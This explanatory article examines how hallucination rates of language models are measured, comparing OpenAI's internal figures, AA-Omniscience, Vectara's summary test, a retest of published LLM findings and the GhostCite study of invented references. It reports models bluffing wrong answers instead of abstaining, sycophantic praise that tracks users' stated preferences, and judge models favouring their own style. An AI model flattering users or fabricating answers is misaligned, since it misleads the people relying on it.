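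A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation is as large as Astra's hallucination rate, though it would hardly matter for a score of 60%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that Astra's system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate the margin of error. A rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 2 percentage points if OpenAI used 100 prompts, and 0.6 points if it used 1,000.

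The launch post also gives each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Results for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October 2026, show how much this setting matters. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports error rates from an internal OpenAI benchmark of prompts that tend to provoke mistakes. It states that the rate at maximum effort fell by 18 points to 4.3%, from which the 22.3% in the table is calculated.

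| Model | Error rate at low effort | Error rate at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 16.7% | 4.3% |

The fall from 53.6% to 16.7% compares an old model with its replacement at low effort. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the result is specific to the benchmark and may differ in ordinary conversations. The 53.6% therefore does not mean that GPT-5.6 Terra was wrong in half of its everyday answers.

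Raising the old model's reasoning effort from low to maximum lowered its error rate by 31 points without any retraining. At low effort, the new model's error rate was 37 points below the old model's. The rate fell by 49 points between the old model at low effort and the new one at maximum effort, but that comparison changes both the model and the effort, so better training does not explain all of it. Greater effort alone does not explain the improvement either, because the new model made fewer errors at low effort than the old one did at maximum effort.

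The choice of prompts could exaggerate the gain. If OpenAI collected questions that its earlier models had answered wrongly, a new model with the same overall accuracy would still do better on them, because some of its mistakes would be on other questions. Help Net Security also reports OpenAI's claim that the new Terra is more likely to indicate when it cannot complete part of a task. That could reduce fabrication in practice, but neither this claim nor the error rates show which reward produced the change.

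### What a hallucination rate counts

Outside organisations also test released models, and some of their results look far worse. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, calculates the hallucination rate only over questions that the model did not answer correctly. If W is the share of wrong answers and A the share of abstentions, the rate is

$$h=\frac{W}{W+A}$$

This formula gives 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini on the SimpleQA results above. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, so it reflects bluffing more directly than a plain error rate does.

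*GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*, a 2026 online commentary, lists the following AA-Omniscience rates. It is a weak source, and its figures are useful mainly for showing the size of the differences.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |

These hallucination rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it does not answer correctly. For GPT-5.4, Aigazine reports a hallucination rate of about 89% and an accuracy of about 50%, so the model would give a wrong answer to about 45% of all the questions and abstain on 5%. A model with a higher hallucination rate can give fewer wrong answers overall. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 94% is wrong on 19%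 of all questions, while one that answers 20% correctly and has a rate of 28% is wrong on 22%.

The high rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are therefore compatible with the low rates OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 in conversation-like tests. AA-Omniscience measures what models do when they don't know the answer, while most claims in an ordinary conversation may be easy. A question about Edwin Tarrow is one of the hard cases, so an average over everyday prompts would reveal little about how a model handles it.

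The commentary attributes DeepSeek's rate to training on large amounts of factual text, which supposedly teaches a model to always have an answer. A ranking of released models cannot establish this, because developers also use different rewards, examples of abstention and instructions.

A test run by the company Vectara measures something else again, whether a summary adds information that is missing from a supplied news article. TechRepublic gives the rates as of August 2025:

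| Model | Summaries with added information |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | between 1.2% and 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.9% |

The reasoning model o3-mini has the lowest rate. Reasoning training therefore does not necessarily make a model unfaithful to a text it is given, even though o3 and o4-mini did badly on questions from memory. Staying faithful to a source and knowing when to abstain appear to be partly separate skills, and a factual reward for one may do little to improve the other.

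The table also shows that GPT-5 mini's summaries contained added information more than three times as often as GPT-5's. A single rate for ChatGPT would be misleading because free users who reached their GPT-5 limit were switched to GPT-5 mini.

### A retest of 50 published findings

Results from old models are often cited long after the models are gone. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over the models' release dates and compared the effect expected in September 2026 with the original one. A relative effect of 1 means that the finding is as strong as when it was published, and 0 means that the effect is gone.

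The researchers counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. They estimate that most of the findings had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely invented a reference, though some other models in the study still did. The original finding counts as "expired," but that label allows up to a fifth of the original effect, which here would mean that 11% of references were invented. Turner (2026) notes in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, his commentary on the study, that the newest models are at or near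 zero.

Other kinds of fabrication have persisted more. Models still invent names of software packages and facts in specialised fields, although less than before. A model that gives better references may therefore still be unreliable about an obscure lawyer. References are unusually easy to check, since a program can look up a title in a database, and developers may have paid special attention to invented references because the problem was notorious.

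The retest of sycophancy found that newer models no longer tend to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it, but that their praise follows the user's stated preference more closely than in the original study. The first result is one of the few findings here about a conversation of more than one turn. One possible explanation for the difference is that a reward can be based on whether a model kept a correct answer, but there is no reference answer for how much praise a piece of work deserves. The retest did not examine training, so it cannot confirm this.

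Language models used as judges now have a stronger bias towards their own text than before, but a weaker bias towards longer answers. Many developers use such judges to choose the better answer for preference rewards, so a judge's bias towards its own style can steer another model towards that style without making its answers more useful.

The study appeared on a website on 2 November 2026 without peer review. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* article about the study and also mentions the lack of peer review. Turner sees an advantage in publishing quickly, since the results might have become outdated during months of review. Readers still have to rely on the researchers to choose which findings to report and to check that they reproduced the original tests. A fitted trend can also obscure a model that behaves as badly as the old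 ones.

### Invented references in published work

The retest seems to conflict with GhostCite, a larger study by researchers at Nankai and Tsinghua universities. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*, the researchers had 13 models produce 375,440 references in 40 fields of computer science and checked whether the works existed. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The share was 51% for GPT-5 and 22% for Claude 4.

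GhostCite tested older models than the ones with near-zero rates in the retest, but the tasks also differed. GhostCite's task called for an average of about 720 references per model and field, and a model may run out of real papers that it remembers. A short literature review needs only a few well-known works. The two studies do not show how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from an easier task.

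Fabricated references can also become more common in published papers while models improve. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit by researchers at Columbia University and other institutions, which found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. The researchers consider language models a likely cause. UA.News reports that Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia, attributes the rise to wider use of the models, including older ones. If a model fabricates references a tenth as often but authors use it for 120 times as many references, the number of fabricated ones still grows twelvefold.

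GhostCite found a smaller increase in computer science after checking 2.2 million references in 56,381 conference papers. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference was between 0.76% and 0.98% in each year from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some of the invalid references predate ChatGPT, so people evidently make such errors without it. Authors also copy mistakes from each other. For example, one wrong version of a paper's title appeared in 16 papers.

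The same team surveyed 94 researchers. Of those who use AI tools, 87% said they always verify the output. Yet 42% of respondents copy ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 44% take no public action when they notice a suspicious reference. A user who never looks up a reference has no reason to click thumbs-down on an invented one, so a reward based on those clicks would miss many invented references.
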